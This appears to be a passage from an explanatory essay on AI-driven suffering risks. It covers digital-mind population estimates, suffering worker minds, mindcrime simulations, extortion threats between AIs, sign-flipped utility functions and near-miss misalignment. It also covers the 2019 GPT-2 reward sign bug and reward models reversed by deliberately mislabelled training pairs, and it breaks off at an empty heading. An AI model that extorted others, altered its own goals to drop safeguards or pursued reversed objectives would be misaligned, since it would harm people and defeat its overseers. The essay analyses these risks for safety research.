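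Larger numbers can still meet it. If one mind in a million suffered instead of one in ten trillion, a single star would have 10^19 sufferers around it, and their total suffering would exceed that of the fish and insects in 40 years. Space settlement has an even larger effect. If each of the 116 million galaxies has as many stars as the Milky Way, about 250 billion, then even with only one sufferer in ten trillion around each star, the total would exceed the last row in well under a second. Most stars are dimmer than the Sun, but adjusting for this would reduce the number of sufferers only about tenfold, which is too little to change the conclusion.

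The choice of animal weights deserves some suspicion, because the comparison looks most dramatic to someone who readily attributes feelings to software but is reluctant to do so for insects. Anyone who takes a simple program's pain seriously should at least be open to the possibility that flies feel pain.

### A case without space travel

Digital minds could become numerous on Earth even if no one ever takes Mercury apart, because they would be easy to copy. Bradley and Saad (2025) point out in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that an AI system takes vastly more computing to develop than to run, and that the same should hold for a brain emulation (a computer model that reproduces the workings of a brain). Whoever trained the first digital mind would therefore already have enough hardware to run a great many copies.

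The following estimate uses hardware of about today's quality:

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for digital minds | 100 gigawatts | Guess, about 3% of the world's electricity use |
| Computing per joule | 10^12 operations | Roughly what AI chips achieve now |
| Computing per mind | 10^15 operations per second | One estimate for the brain, possibly wrong by orders of magnitude |
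| Share suffering severely | One in ten | Guess |

The electricity would power 10^23 operations per second, enough to run 100 million minds, ten million of which would suffer. That would be a catastrophe on the scale of a large country, but it would have to last a thousand years to match our figure for the victims of human cruelty and 20,000 years to match all human suffering.

Running digital minds faster would not close the gap without more hardware or cheaper computing. Computer circuits switch far faster than neurons do, and Mogensen, Saad and Butlin note in *Digital Minds* that a digital mind could conceivably pack many lifetimes of experience into a few hours. Ten lifetimes in ten hours would mean running about 600,000 times faster than a human brain. But a mind running that fast also uses 600,000 times as much computing per second, so a data centre that could run 600,000 minds at human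 speed could run only one at the higher speed. The total years of experience per day would stay the same.

Running a digital mind faster changes who bears the suffering and how soon anyone could stop it, because one mind could live through centuries of misery in a single weekend, before engineers returned to work. At the moment, detailed brain models run slower than the brain activity they simulate. Bradley and Saad describe a supercomputer model of the human cerebellum, with about 68 billion neurons, that ran 600 times slower than real time.

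For suffering on Earth to quickly exceed the total in human history, then, there would have to be many more minds. The best-known forecasts are in *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), which surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including AI researchers, philosophers, professional forecasters and specialists in digital minds. Respondents estimated how long after the first digital mind it would take for all digital minds together to match the "welfare capacity" of various numbers of humans. Welfare capacity is the capacity to be benefited or harmed in a way that matters morally.

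| Humans matched | Median answer | Mean, leaving out those who said "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | 12.9 years |
| 1 million | 2 years | 33.2 years |
| 1 billion | 5 years | 89.2 years |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 497.6 years |

The means are so much longer because a few people expected growth to take centuries or millennia. The participants also had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. One objected that this more or less assumes digital minds are easy to make, and so favours fast growth.

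The forecast for a billion digital minds is much more plausible than the one for a trillion. One working assumption in the survey is that digital minds will use energy about as efficiently as humans do. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so a billion digital minds would need 20 gigawatts, which would take many data centres but not an implausible number. A trillion would need 20 terawatts, roughly as much power as humanity now uses for everything. Caviola and Saad's report also includes an argument that the 10^27 operations per second needed for a trillion minds might be available in time, because the computing used to train AI models has been growing 4.6-fold a year and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. But both rates are for training AI models. Companies can train bigger models by spending more on each one, without the world's stock of chips growing at the same rate. More efficient training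 also doesn't necessarily reduce the computing a mind needs to feel something.

If there were a trillion digital minds and a tenth of them suffered severely, their suffering would pass our figure for human cruelty in about five weeks and all human suffering in two years. Dung (2023) argues in *How to deal with risks of AI suffering* that digital minds could suffer more than farmed animals by many orders of magnitude. A trillion minds suffering at this rate would match the animal-years spent in factory farms since 1970 within about three years, even if a chicken's suffering counted as much as theirs, but would need four million years to match wild fish. So a future confined to Earth could make the popular claim true, but it would meet the formal definition of an s-risk only if wild animals count for almost nothing.

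All this still depends on the one-in-ten figure. Welfare capacity covers happiness as well as suffering, and Caviola and Saad found no agreement about which would predominate, though opinion leaned slightly towards happiness. Optimists expected people to design digital minds for well-being, or the minds to modify themselves. Pessimists expected developers to ignore the minds' well-being, and some worried about intense suffering during training.

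Copies also make suffering hard to count. If two computers run exactly the same program and the program is in pain, some philosophers would say there are two pains and others only one. Caviola and Saad looked for a rule for telling one digital mind from another, but gave up and let their participants decide for themselves.

### Could a digital mind suffer?

If computers can't feel anything, the Earth-bound case fails, and the 10^25 supposed minds around a star are machinery that can't suffer. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) describes the two sides of this question as substrate neutrality, the view that a mind can be conscious whatever it is made of, and biological essentialism, the view that only living things can be conscious.

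In the best-known argument for substrate neutrality, which the philosopher David Chalmers developed in the 1990s, a surgeon replaces all of a patient's neurons, one at a time, with chips that respond to neighbouring neurons exactly as the originals did. The patient therefore behaves normally throughout and keeps reporting that everything feels the same. If experience required living tissue, it would have to fade or vanish during the process, while the patient went on describing it in detail. Supporters find this very hard to believe, and infer that experience depends on the brain's organisation rather than its material.

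An opponent can accept the strange result, or deny that a chip could do everything a neuron does. Some biological essentialists think consciousness needs metabolism, the chemical processes that keep a living thing alive, and others think it needs particular substances in the brain. On either view, a computer model of a brain in pain may not feel pain, just as a computer model of a storm isn't wet.

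I find the replacement argument strong for emulations but much weaker for chatbots, whose designers didn't copy a brain. This matters for the forecasts because Caviola and Saad's participants thought brain simulations were the kind of computer system most likely to be capable of experience, yet expected the first digital mind to be a machine-learning system. Emulation is a long way off. Bradley and Saad report that researchers have only recently begun to simulate the whole nervous system of a worm with 302 neurons, imperfectly and for only a few of its behaviours.

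Progress in AI has not settled the dispute either. Some participants argued that if today's systems are unconscious, then intelligence can grow without any conscious experience. Others suspected that people had changed their criteria for consciousness as AI improved, since observers ten years ago might well have called the same systems conscious if they had appeared overnight.

Dung explains why a test is so hard to devise. Scientists disagree about which theory of consciousness is right, and the theories are too vague to apply to machines with any confidence. On some obvious readings, most of the prominent theories imply that a network of fewer than ten units is conscious. Behaviour is not a much better guide, because engineers can build a system to show almost any proposed sign of feeling without whatever normally underlies it. No experiment could refute someone who holds that a machine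 organised exactly like a human would still feel nothing. Even a conscious machine might not suffer, since it might see colours or have something like thoughts without anything ever feeling bad to it.

The surveys measure little besides opinion. The median participant in Caviola and Saad's survey gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that somebody will ever create one. The median chance of this happening was 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. These figures apply only to minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. In a larger survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), AI researchers and members of the American public both gave a median 50% chance that AI systems would have subjective experience by 2050.

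Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who take digital minds seriously, and their data give some support to this concern. For 2040, the median estimate was about 50% among both specialists in digital minds and AI experts, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among professional forecasters. There were only seven forecasters, so this is weak evidence, but they also had the least professional interest in the subject.

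### What the doubt does to the total

Multiplying the trillion sufferers around our star by a 73% chance gives 730 billion, still about six times the 117 billion humans ever born. A 10% chance gives 100 billion, slightly below that total. The comparison is this sensitive to the probability because the example assumed that such a small share of minds suffer. If one mind in a billion suffered, the product would stay above 117 billion until the probability fell to about one in 85,000.

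But these products are easy to misread, because the 73% is only the chance that someone creates at least one digital mind. The chance that 10^25 of them will live around a star must be lower, and the survey did not ask about it.

The product, 730 billion, is an average weighted by probability. If the only doubt is whether computers can suffer, the star has either a trillion sufferers or none. An insurance company can spread its risk by taking on many customers, but making more copies of a digital mind doesn't spread this risk, because whether any of them can suffer depends on the same unknown fact about consciousness. How to weigh a small chance of suffering on this scale is a separate problem.

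Biological humans could also become very numerous, though on a far smaller scale. Bostrom's fallback estimate is 10^10 people around each star, or 10^23 in the supercluster. If one in ten trillion of them suffered severely, that would be ten billion people, fewer than a tenth of the humans ever born. If one in a million did, it would be 10^17. The first premise of the scale argument can therefore hold without sentient computers, but only if biological humans, or the animals they bring with them, spread across a great many stars.

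## How could a mistake in an AI's goals cause suffering and not only extinction?

In the standard account of how a misaligned AI fails, it kills everyone and leaves a universe without value, but also without pain. A star could have room for 10^25 minds, but there might be none because the AI may have no use for them. Anyone who predicts astronomical suffering has to explain why an AI would create minds or keep them alive, and why those minds would suffer.

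### The default is an empty world

The standard argument starts from a goal that has nothing to do with people, such as making paperclips. People occupy land, use energy and might switch the AI off, so an AI with that goal does better without them. Even a modest goal may not make it stop. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it has made them, it can always build more equipment to become more certain that there are ten. *But why would the AI kill us?* extends the argument from humans to all sentient life that began on Earth, which a truly indifferent AI would also destroy.

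Sotala and Gloor describe "value extinction", in which some form of humanity survives but an AI runs the future according to values that everyone alive today would consider worthless. Writers on AI risk usually assign a value of zero to both this future and human extinction.

Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, as DiGiovanni points out, so most alignment failures wouldn't produce an AI that aims to increase it. But an AI with such a goal would have no reason to prevent suffering either. If the most efficient way to make paperclips involved creating a trillion miserable minds, an AI whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible would create them.

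### Workers that feel pain

A superintelligence that wanted to use the resources of many planets would need a great many machines, some too far away to control directly, so it would build robots and programs that could make their own decisions. Sotala and Gloor argue that these workers might suffer. Pain or something like it guides behaviour in a wide variety of animals, which suggests that it may be the simplest way to guide behaviour, and an AI that cared only about efficiency might build it into its workers. Empathy might not stop the AI, because humans evolved empathy from having to live with one another, and an AI with no equals would not have that need.

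The workers might also have very little happiness to make up for their pain. Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, who suggests that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing in fear, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration that build skills and resources. If an AI supplied everything its workers needed and used them only to do their jobs, negative emotions might be more useful to it than positive ones.

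This argument is weakest where it moves from evolution to engineering. Evolution could only modify the animals it already had, whereas an engineer can make a thermostat correct the temperature without making it feel cold. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, allows that efficient components might be conscious, but notes that a system of pleasure and pain isn't obviously part of the most efficient design. Without such a system, the components would exist and sometimes die, but wouldn't suffer. The philosopher David Pearce suggests that minds could also steer by "gradients of bliss", moving from lesser pleasures towards greater ones without ever feeling pain.

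If painless workers perform as well as suffering ones and need no more resources, even a slight preference against suffering would be enough to make an AI choose them. If they need slightly more, an AI indifferent to suffering has no reason to use the extra resources. Nobody knows which is true, because nobody knows what makes a system suffer.

A well-meaning AI could also choose to create miserable workers. Sotala and Gloor imagine a classical utilitarian superintelligence that takes literally Bostrom's estimate that every second of delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives. Spending a year designing painless robots would then lose about 3 × 10^21 lives. If a miserable life is as bad as a happy one is good, the AI would rather create up to that many miserable workers than wait the year.

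Suffering could also be a by-product of a goal that sounds harmless. DiGiovanni considers a civilisation that spreads wildlife to other planets, either by making them habitable or by sending simple organisms and letting them evolve. If the civilisation does nothing about hunger, disease and predators, animals on each planet could suffer as animals on Earth do. An AI might cause this suffering while following its instructions, if its makers told it to fill the galaxy with life but forgot to specify what that life should be like.

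### Mindcrime

An AI might also cause suffering just by thinking. Bostrom suggested the word "mindcrime" for cases in which an AI's own computations do moral harm, for instance because they contain conscious beings who suffer.

An AI might need to predict how a particular woman will respond to an offer. A model based only on her age and income would predict poorly. Adding her memories, beliefs and fears would improve the prediction, but at some level of detail the model may itself be a person. It need not be the same person as the woman, or believe that it is. The AI may then run the model thousands of times under different conditions and delete it after each run.

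Existing statistical techniques such as Monte Carlo methods run many possible versions of a system, though nobody thinks those versions are people. Even dull tasks can require modeling minds. Arbital's example is reading the instructions for a toaster oven, which involves working out what the writer meant.

Nonhuman minds could also be victims. An AI might model alien civilisations to find out whether it should expect to meet any, or model future versions of itself before deciding how to change its design. Even if the AI is not conscious, some of the designs it considers might be. DiGiovanni adds that detailed simulations of whole worlds could improve complicated plans, so civilisations with very different goals would have a reason to run them. Removing the suffering from a simulation would take work and make it less accurate.

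The number of victims could become very large because an AI could run many models of each person. *Mindcrime* raises the possibility of a disaster orders of magnitude larger than the Holocaust, the Mongol conquests or all human tragedy to date. If each simulated person suffered severely for one hour before deletion, the AI would have to run about 88 trillion models, or 11,000 for every person now alive, to match the ten billion years of severe suffering we assumed for all victims of human cruelty. A large computer system might be able to do that, but meeting the formal definition of an s-risk would require enormously more suffering.

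But a simulated person doesn't have to suffer. An AI studying shopping habits would mostly simulate people shopping on an ordinary day. Deleting them might be a serious wrong, depending on one's view of ending a life after an hour, but it would not be mass suffering. For that, the AI would have to study something painful or ignore what the people in its simulations went through.

A very capable AI might also not need to simulate anyone exactly. People can predict how a crowd will leave a stadium without imagining each person's childhood, and an efficient program could similarly work with probabilities that cover many possible people at once. *Mindcrime* accepts this but warns that even an abstract model might contain enough of a person to be conscious.

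Yudkowsky proposed a partial safeguard called a nonperson predicate, a test that sorts programs into "definitely not a person" and "don't know". The test may return "don't know" for a harmless program, but it must never label a person "definitely not a person". A test that always returned "don't know" would satisfy this rule but be useless, because the AI needs permission to run something. Approving whole classes of program is also risky. Even a general gravity simulator could in principle run a person, because an enormous system of moving masses could act as a computer. An AI looking for the closest substitute for a forbidden model of a human would be unusually likely to find such a loophole.

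People cannot simply ask an AI to devise the test either, because the AI might simulate humans thinking for a thousand years to predict what they would conclude about consciousness. In the comments on the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that this exaggerates the difficulty. He argued that an AI needs only a primitive understanding of a person's views to see that the person would object to being literally simulated, and that it could avoid doubtful cases or ask about them. Yudkowsky thought that reliable answers would require a far deeper understanding of people. Christiano's argument seems stronger for an AI that is already trying to respect people's wishes. It does not address the danger from an indifferent AI, and he did not claim that it did.

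### People kept alive under a bad goal

A goal that refers to people gives an AI a reason not to kill them. Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for cases in which an AI does what someone asked in a way that nobody wanted. *Superintelligence 12* gives the example of an AI that is asked to make people smile and finds that controlling their facial muscles is more reliable than improving their lives. The AI has to keep the people alive so that they can smile, but nothing in its goal concerns how they feel.

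An AI with mistaken goals could keep people alive without making them suffer. It might sedate everyone, or alter their brain chemistry so that they are blissful but helpless. People would suffer only if the AI could achieve its goals more easily with them awake and in distress, or if it left them in distress because helping them would not serve those goals.

If all eight billion people alive today suffered severely under such a regime, their suffering would pass our figure for the victims of human cruelty in 15 months, and our figure for all human suffering in 25 years. So the popular claim does not depend on digital minds or space travel, though eight billion people would fall far short of the formal threshold.

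An AI could also learn its values from people and pick up the wrong ones. In Victorian London, some opponents of anaesthesia in childbirth objected that the drugs might cause "lascivious" dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. Sotala and Gloor use this episode to illustrate what they call flawed realisation, in which an AI gets human values mostly right but with a mistake that ruins the result. A system that learned from the historical record might give too much weight to beliefs like this one, or to the long tradition of enjoying the punishment of wrongdoers. They also consider an AI instructed to give every living person a planet or a galaxy and to make no rules about what happens there. Most people might use theirs kindly, but some of the eight billion owners would not.

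### Threats between AIs

An AI may also cause suffering because another AI dislikes suffering. For example, a superintelligence with human values and one that maximises paperclips might dispute a region of space. The paperclip maximiser could threaten to create a trillion tortured minds unless its rival withdraws. It has no interest in torture itself. The threat works only because the rival cares about suffering, and it would be pointless against another paperclip maximiser.

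If the rival gives in, nobody gets hurt. The danger is that it refuses and the other AI does what it said it would. Let the threatener gain 10% of the region if its rival gives in, and let carrying out the threat cost it 1%. If it has committed itself in advance to following through, and p is the chance that the rival gives in, the threat pays on average when

10p > 1 − p,

which means when p is greater than 1/11, or about 9%. With these invented numbers, it would be profitable to make threats that fail nine times out of ten, and every failure would end in torture.

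When this happens, both sides end up worse off than if they had made a deal, so both have an incentive to avoid it. DiGiovanni answers that rational humans have the same incentive and still go to war. Political scientists such as James Fearon have studied why. Each side may have private information about its own strength and a reason to exaggerate it, or neither may be able to trust the other to keep a bargain. Greater intelligence would not automatically solve either problem.

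A reputation for never giving in to threats would help by bringing p close to zero, so that threats would not be worth making. But this only works if the other side believes the reputation before committing to a threat.

This route requires at least two powerful AIs, or one AI and another party that it wants to coerce. Concern for suffering makes a party easier to coerce in this way. Sotala and Gloor discuss fallback goals, simple aims that take over if an AI's main goal fails a safety check. They warn that if the fallback goal were "reduce suffering", which looks like an obvious choice, other superintelligences could create suffering to make that AI do what they want.

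### The near miss and the sign flip

In the cases so far, the AI is indifferent to suffering or uses it as a tool. In an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik worries about AIs whose goals come close to human values, because a small mistake in an AI's goals can then do far more damage than a large one. A paperclip maximiser has no special interest in creatures that feel. An AI whose goals are closer to what humans care about is more likely to fill the universe with minds like ours, or to treat suffering as something important.

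His simplest example is SignFlip. Let V be a utility function, a rule that scores every possible future, with higher scores for futures that people prefer. An AI that works properly looks for the future with the highest V. If an error puts a minus sign in front of V, the AI looks for the future with the highest −V, which is the one with the lowest V. A future that scored −1,000 now scores 1,000, so the AI uses all its ability to bring about the worst future it can reach.

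The more accurately V describes suffering, the worse a flip would be. If V measured suffering crudely, by counting tears, the flipped AI would try to produce tears, and it could do that without causing suffering, for example by using onions. If V described suffering perfectly, the AI would know exactly what to produce. Including more beings in V also makes a flip worse. An AI whose V leaves out insects has no reason to torment them after a flip, but if campaigners persuade the world that insects matter and V includes them as a result, the flipped AI would torment insects too.

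In Tomasik's second example, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures. It tries, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it builds creatures with mildly abnormal brains who live with depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Tomasik expects far less suffering per unit of resources here than under SignFlip, where the AI's goal is reversed, because this AI isn't trying to cause suffering. He regards this example as slightly more realistic, though still too simple.

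Concern for animals could also backfire. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so if the resources needed to simulate a brain are proportional to its number of neurons, simulating one human takes as much as simulating about 28 cows. If a cow's suffering counts a tenth as much as a human's, a universe of miserable cows would contain nearly three times as much suffering as a universe of miserable humans built with the same resources.

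What V contains affects the two failures differently. Positive utilitarians, a mostly hypothetical group, care only about happiness. Negative utilitarians care only about suffering.

| What V counts | AI works properly | Sign flip | AI has a slightly wrong idea of a happy mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | Paperclips everywhere | No paperclips | Does not apply |
| Happiness only | Vast numbers of happy minds | No happiness, perhaps no minds | Vast numbers of disturbed minds |
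| Happiness and suffering | Vast numbers of happy minds | As much suffering as possible | Vast numbers of disturbed minds |
| Suffering only | No suffering, perhaps no minds | As much suffering as possible | Few minds or none |

Tomasik concludes that the safest set of values to give an AI depends on which mistake its developers make, which they can't know in advance. Of the three moral views, the one that counts only happiness is safest if a sign error makes the AI minimize what it was meant to maximize, but the one that counts only suffering is safest if the AI misunderstands happiness.

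Near misses also happen in ordinary life. In 2016 John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received a fake security warning from hackers. Charles Delavan, a campaign aide, replied that it was "a legitimate email" and that Podesta should change his password. Delavan later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". A reply of gibberish would have done no harm, but one that was two letters away from correct helped the hackers get in. Tomasik also describes the Buddhist custom of buying captive animals to free them, which has created a trade in which hunters trap birds for release and then trap them again. The trade exists only because people care about the birds. These cases make the pattern believable, but they are not evidence of how often it would occur in an AI.

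### A curve with a hump

Tomasik compares near-miss risk to the Laffer curve in economics, on which a tax raises no revenue at a rate of 0% or 100% and the most at some rate in between. In his version, the risk rises to a peak and then falls as people do more alignment research. With no research, the risk is almost zero because nobody has aimed at human values, and the result is something like a paperclip maximiser. With perfect research, the risk is zero because the AI has exactly the right values.

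More alignment research therefore increases near-miss risk before the peak and reduces it after, but nobody knows where the peak is. DiGiovanni gives near misses as one of several reasons to doubt that more alignment work reliably reduces s-risks.

The left end of the curve looks doubtful for AI systems trained on human writing. Such systems learn a great deal about pain, happiness and revenge whether or not anyone works on alignment, and DiGiovanni mentions that they could pick up people's vengeful habits. So an AI that nobody tried to align might be much closer to human concerns than a paperclip maximiser is.

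Putting alignment on a single axis is also a simplification. *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns against assuming that a system which acts nicely 95% of the time must be 95% nice. Two AIs could be equally far from human values, with one wrong about architecture and the other wrong about whether pain is bad. The amount of alignment research therefore matters less for near-miss risk than which errors it removes first.

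The curve leaves out every source of suffering except near misses. A world at its far left has almost no near-miss risk but could still contain worker minds in pain and simulations of wild animals.

### One chance in a million

Should people even want an AI to dislike suffering? Tomasik gives a deliberately simple calculation. Let M be the most suffering that anyone could create in the reachable universe, and suppose that the future will contain a millionth of M by default. Giving the AI an aversion to suffering can at best remove that millionth. If the aversion gets reversed, the AI creates the full amount. With p as the chance of reversal, the expected suffering is

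- M/1,000,000 without the aversion
- p × M with it, if it removes all suffering whenever it works

The second is larger whenever p is greater than one in a million, so above that chance the aversion does more harm than good.

The result follows because reversing an AI's goal is much worse for someone who wants less of a rare thing than for someone who wants more of it. The universe contains very few paperclips, so someone who wants more of them would lose almost nothing if their AI destroyed paperclips instead. Someone who wants fewer could gain only a little if the AI worked as intended, but could lose a great deal if it made paperclips instead.

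It also depends heavily on its assumptions, each of which one can change separately:

| Assumption | Chance of a sign flip above which the aversion does more harm than good |
|---|---|
| Tomasik's original numbers | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| The aversion removes only half the default suffering | About 1 in 2,000,000 |
| A flipped AI manages only 1% of the possible suffering | 1 in 10,000 |
| The default future already holds 1% of the possible suffering | 1 in 100 |
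| Happiness counts equally, and a working AI creates as much of it as a flipped one creates suffering | About 1 in 2 |

The last row concerns giving an AI human values as a whole, since an aversion to suffering wouldn't create any happiness by itself. It makes by far the largest difference. The one-in-a-million result is a problem for people who care only or mainly about suffering. A classical utilitarian who thinks the best future would be as good as the worst would be bad should give the AI human values unless a sign flip is about as likely as not.

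The argument also assumes that a sign flip is dangerous only if somebody has added an aversion to suffering. But an AI with anything like ordinary human values already treats suffering as bad, so the added aversion would account for only part of the risk. The starting figure of a millionth is only an illustration. Tomasik does not estimate how much suffering the future will hold, and he has no settled opinion on whether the argument succeeds. He thinks it helps when people who can research such questions care about suffering, but he is less sure about trying to build that concern into an AI.

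### Would anyone fail to notice?

Engineers can guard against simple sign errors. Error-correcting memory repairs a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, and Tomasik suggests having separate teams specify the utility function independently. If each of three teams has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reversing the sign, and the system refuses to start unless all three agree, the chance that all of them make the mistake is one in a billion, far below the threshold in his example. But this figure assumes that their errors are independent. If all three teams work from the same ambiguous document, it could lead them all to reverse the sign, and the system would still start. A bug has already reversed the training goal of one language model, though the stakes were low.

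These checks help much less with MisconfiguredMinds, where no single symbol is wrong. Three teams might share the same mistaken idea of happiness because everyone holds it.

A more basic objection is that a superintelligence would know what its makers meant. Bostrom and Tomasik agree that it would, but they answer that knowing what people meant is different from caring about it. The AI that controls facial muscles understands that people wanted to be happy, but its goal is to produce smiles. Pinker's best-known complaint about AI disaster stories supports them here. He writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", meaning that a clever machine need not want power. By the same reasoning, it need not want to do what its makers intended.

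The answer is weaker if the AI's goal itself depends on understanding what its designers meant. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* proposed telling an AI to make ten paperclips without killing anyone or disturbing the world, and argued that an AI unable to understand the second half of that instruction could hardly understand "make ten paperclips" either. Designers who can get an AI to aim at what they meant, rather than at a fixed formula, have prevented many perverse results. They still have to make sure the AI really has that aim, because a mistake there could give it a different goal even if it understands the intended one very well.

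Another commenter objected that an AI might not have a single objective. People pursue many goals and accept results that are good enough, and a sensibly designed machine might do the same, which would leave no single sign to flip. Tomasik himself assumes that humanity has one coherent utility function only for the sake of the example. The objection makes the pure form of SignFlip less believable, but it doesn't address an AI that has several goals and is wrong about one of them.

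Tomasik is also unsure whether near misses are the worst danger, and writes that he doesn't know enough to have a firm opinion. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might have learned enough about human values to avoid the worst agonies, such as torture or being eaten alive, while a paperclip maximiser would simulate them if it found the results useful. Many near-miss AIs might also misunderstand sentience so badly that they created very little of it. An AI with perfectly human values could be dangerous too, since humans have vengeful impulses and many have approved of eternal torment for unbelievers. But near misses might still be the worst danger, because SignFlip and more realistic errors close to it could be so devastating that they would matter even if they were very unlikely.

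### Keeping designs far from the worst outcomes

Designers could build an AI that no small error would turn into a torturer, instead of relying on checks to catch every error. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, which Yudkowsky last edited in 2017, sets out this principle. A hyperexistential risk is the risk of an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. Yudkowsky wants designs to be "widely separated" from anything that could cause such an outcome, meaning that no short series of changes leads from one to the other.

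An AI that contains an exact statement of V fails this test, because one misplaced minus sign would make it maximise −V. The exact statement is dangerous even without an error. If the AI is vulnerable to extortion, an enemy could use V to identify the most effective threat, which is to bring about the future with the lowest score.

Yudkowsky thinks it is practical to keep an AI well away from causing a fate worse than extinction, because that is a much smaller target and the AI would have to pick out particular terrible states. He doesn't ask for the same distance from ordinary extinction because he thinks it is impossible. Anything powerful enough to save the world is close to something that could destroy it, so the best people can do is prevent the errors that lead from one to the other. Similarly, a calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is very close to one that gets −34, and nobody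 worries about it.

The entry first considers a decoy. Designers add a term W to the AI's utility function V, giving U = V + W. W makes something harmless the worst possible event, such as a piece of paper with a particular meaningless string of characters on it. If the sign of U flips, the AI covers the universe with these pieces of paper instead of torturing anyone. Likewise, an extortionist would threaten to print them instead of threatening torture.

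The decoy fails because the AI can reason about its own goals. It would notice that nobody would produce the paper if W didn't exist, so the easiest way to prevent the event is to leave W out of the next version of itself. A repaired decoy would use an event that sometimes happens anyway, so that deleting W wouldn't prevent it. The designers would then have to adjust its weight carefully, or the working AI would spend all its effort preventing the event and neglect V.

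Yudkowsky's preferred solution is to build an early AI without a complete description of human values, and in particular without any description of the things people consider worse than death. The AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid affecting the world except in ways its operators had approved. If it learned from examples, the people labelling them would label both death and torture "bad". Reversing the AI's goals might still kill everyone, but nothing in those goals would make it aim for torture in particular.

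Readers of the entry found two problems with this. First, an AI that treats all terrible outcomes as equally bad would have no preference if events forced a choice between extinction and something worse. Nor would it grant the wish of a severely ill patient who begged to die. Second, learning what people value usually means learning what they want to avoid, because values are comparisons. To learn that someone values being free of pain, a system has to compare that state with being in pain.

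AI systems trained on human writing make the second problem harder. Their training data includes descriptions of torture, and removing all of them would be difficult and would make the systems worse at recognising torture. Yudkowsky's principle might still hold, because it concerns what an AI's goals refer to, not everything the AI knows. But it would then depend on keeping the AI's goals separate from its knowledge.

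The safeguard also covers only some routes to suffering, namely reversed goals and threats. An AI with no concept of a fate worse than death could still build workers that feel pain, or run simulations full of people, because neither requires it to aim at suffering. For those cases, *Mindcrime* suggests an AI that models other minds only through a narrow class of models that almost certainly can't feel. Such an AI would be poor at understanding people, including working out what they want from it.

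## Have errors of this kind appeared in real AI systems?

### The GPT-2 sign error

In 2019 a programming mistake at OpenAI caused a language model to learn to write the text that its human raters would like least. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) describe the mistake in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They were teaching GPT-2, an early model with 774 million adjustable numbers, to continue passages from books in a particular style, such as a cheerful one. People read four continuations of a passage and picked the best. The researchers used about 5,000 of these choices to train a reward model, a second network that predicts how much people will like a text. They then trained GPT-2 to write text that the reward model scored highly.

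Text can score highly and still be nonsense. To keep GPT-2 close to normal English, Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty, which made the full reward

R = r − βK,

where r is the reward model's score, K measures how far the text has drifted from what the original GPT-2 would write, and β sets the size of the penalty.

The bug reversed the sign of the reward R, and it also separately reversed the sign of the penalty for drift, βK. Ziegler and colleagues give only a short account, but the result they describe fits a reward of −r − βK, in which the two reversals of the penalty cancel out. The model still had to write fluent English, but it was now rewarded for English that people disliked. If the bug had only turned R into −R, the model would have aimed for −r + βK, which rewards drift. The output would have been gibberish, and anyone who looked at it would have known that something was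 wrong.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a model whose raters were told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the passage it started from was innocent. The researchers were asleep while it trained and discovered the problem only when training had finished. The paper suggests a remedy from car manufacturing, Toyota's Andon cord, which would have let any rater stop the training.

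This is a small real example of Tomasik's SignFlip. It supports his point that a better description of what people dislike makes a flip worse, because the rule against explicit text determined what the reversed model wrote. The case also gives less reason to expect that independent checks will catch such errors, since one bug reversed two signs and the second reversal hid the first.

But nobody suffered, except perhaps any raters who had to read the results. GPT-2 wrote 24 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time and could not take any other action. Explicit text ranked lowest only because the raters had been instructed to rate it that way, so the flip produced text that people had marked as bad, which is much less serious than the worst thing that could happen to them.

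### Reversals without a typing error

A reward model can also end up reversed because of what it learned. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes reward models trained on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single field, medicine or finance, with the harmful answer labelled as the better one. All were versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Researchers then tested them on 799 pairs from eight fields. The table shows, for five of those fields, the share of pairs in which a model scored the harmful answer higher.

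| Field of the test | Original language model | Language model trained on finance | Reward model trained on finance | Reward model trained on medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 16% | 62% | 97% | 99% |
| Financial | 13% | 64% | 100% | 83% |
| Legal | 15% | 77% | 100% | 97% |
| Home safety | 15% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Relationships | 47% | 80% | 90% | 55% |

The reward models reversed almost completely, even in fields they had not been trained on. Language models changed much less when the researchers trained them on the same pairs. No language model based on Qwen3-8B, another open model, favoured the harmful answer in more than 49% of pairs in any field. The comparison is imperfect because a reward model's normal output is a score, while the researchers tested the language models by measuring which of two prewritten answers each rated as more probable. A language model might rate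 a harmful answer as more probable without ever writing one like it.

Developers use reward models to train other systems, so a reversed one could do the same damage as OpenAI's bug. Three teams checking the code for a wrong sign would not find the error. But someone first had to supply 1,000 pairs with reversed labels, and "harmful" here means things like bad legal or financial advice. Some of that advice would hurt people who followed it, but the experiment did not test whether the reward models preferred suffering itself.

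### Emergent misalignment

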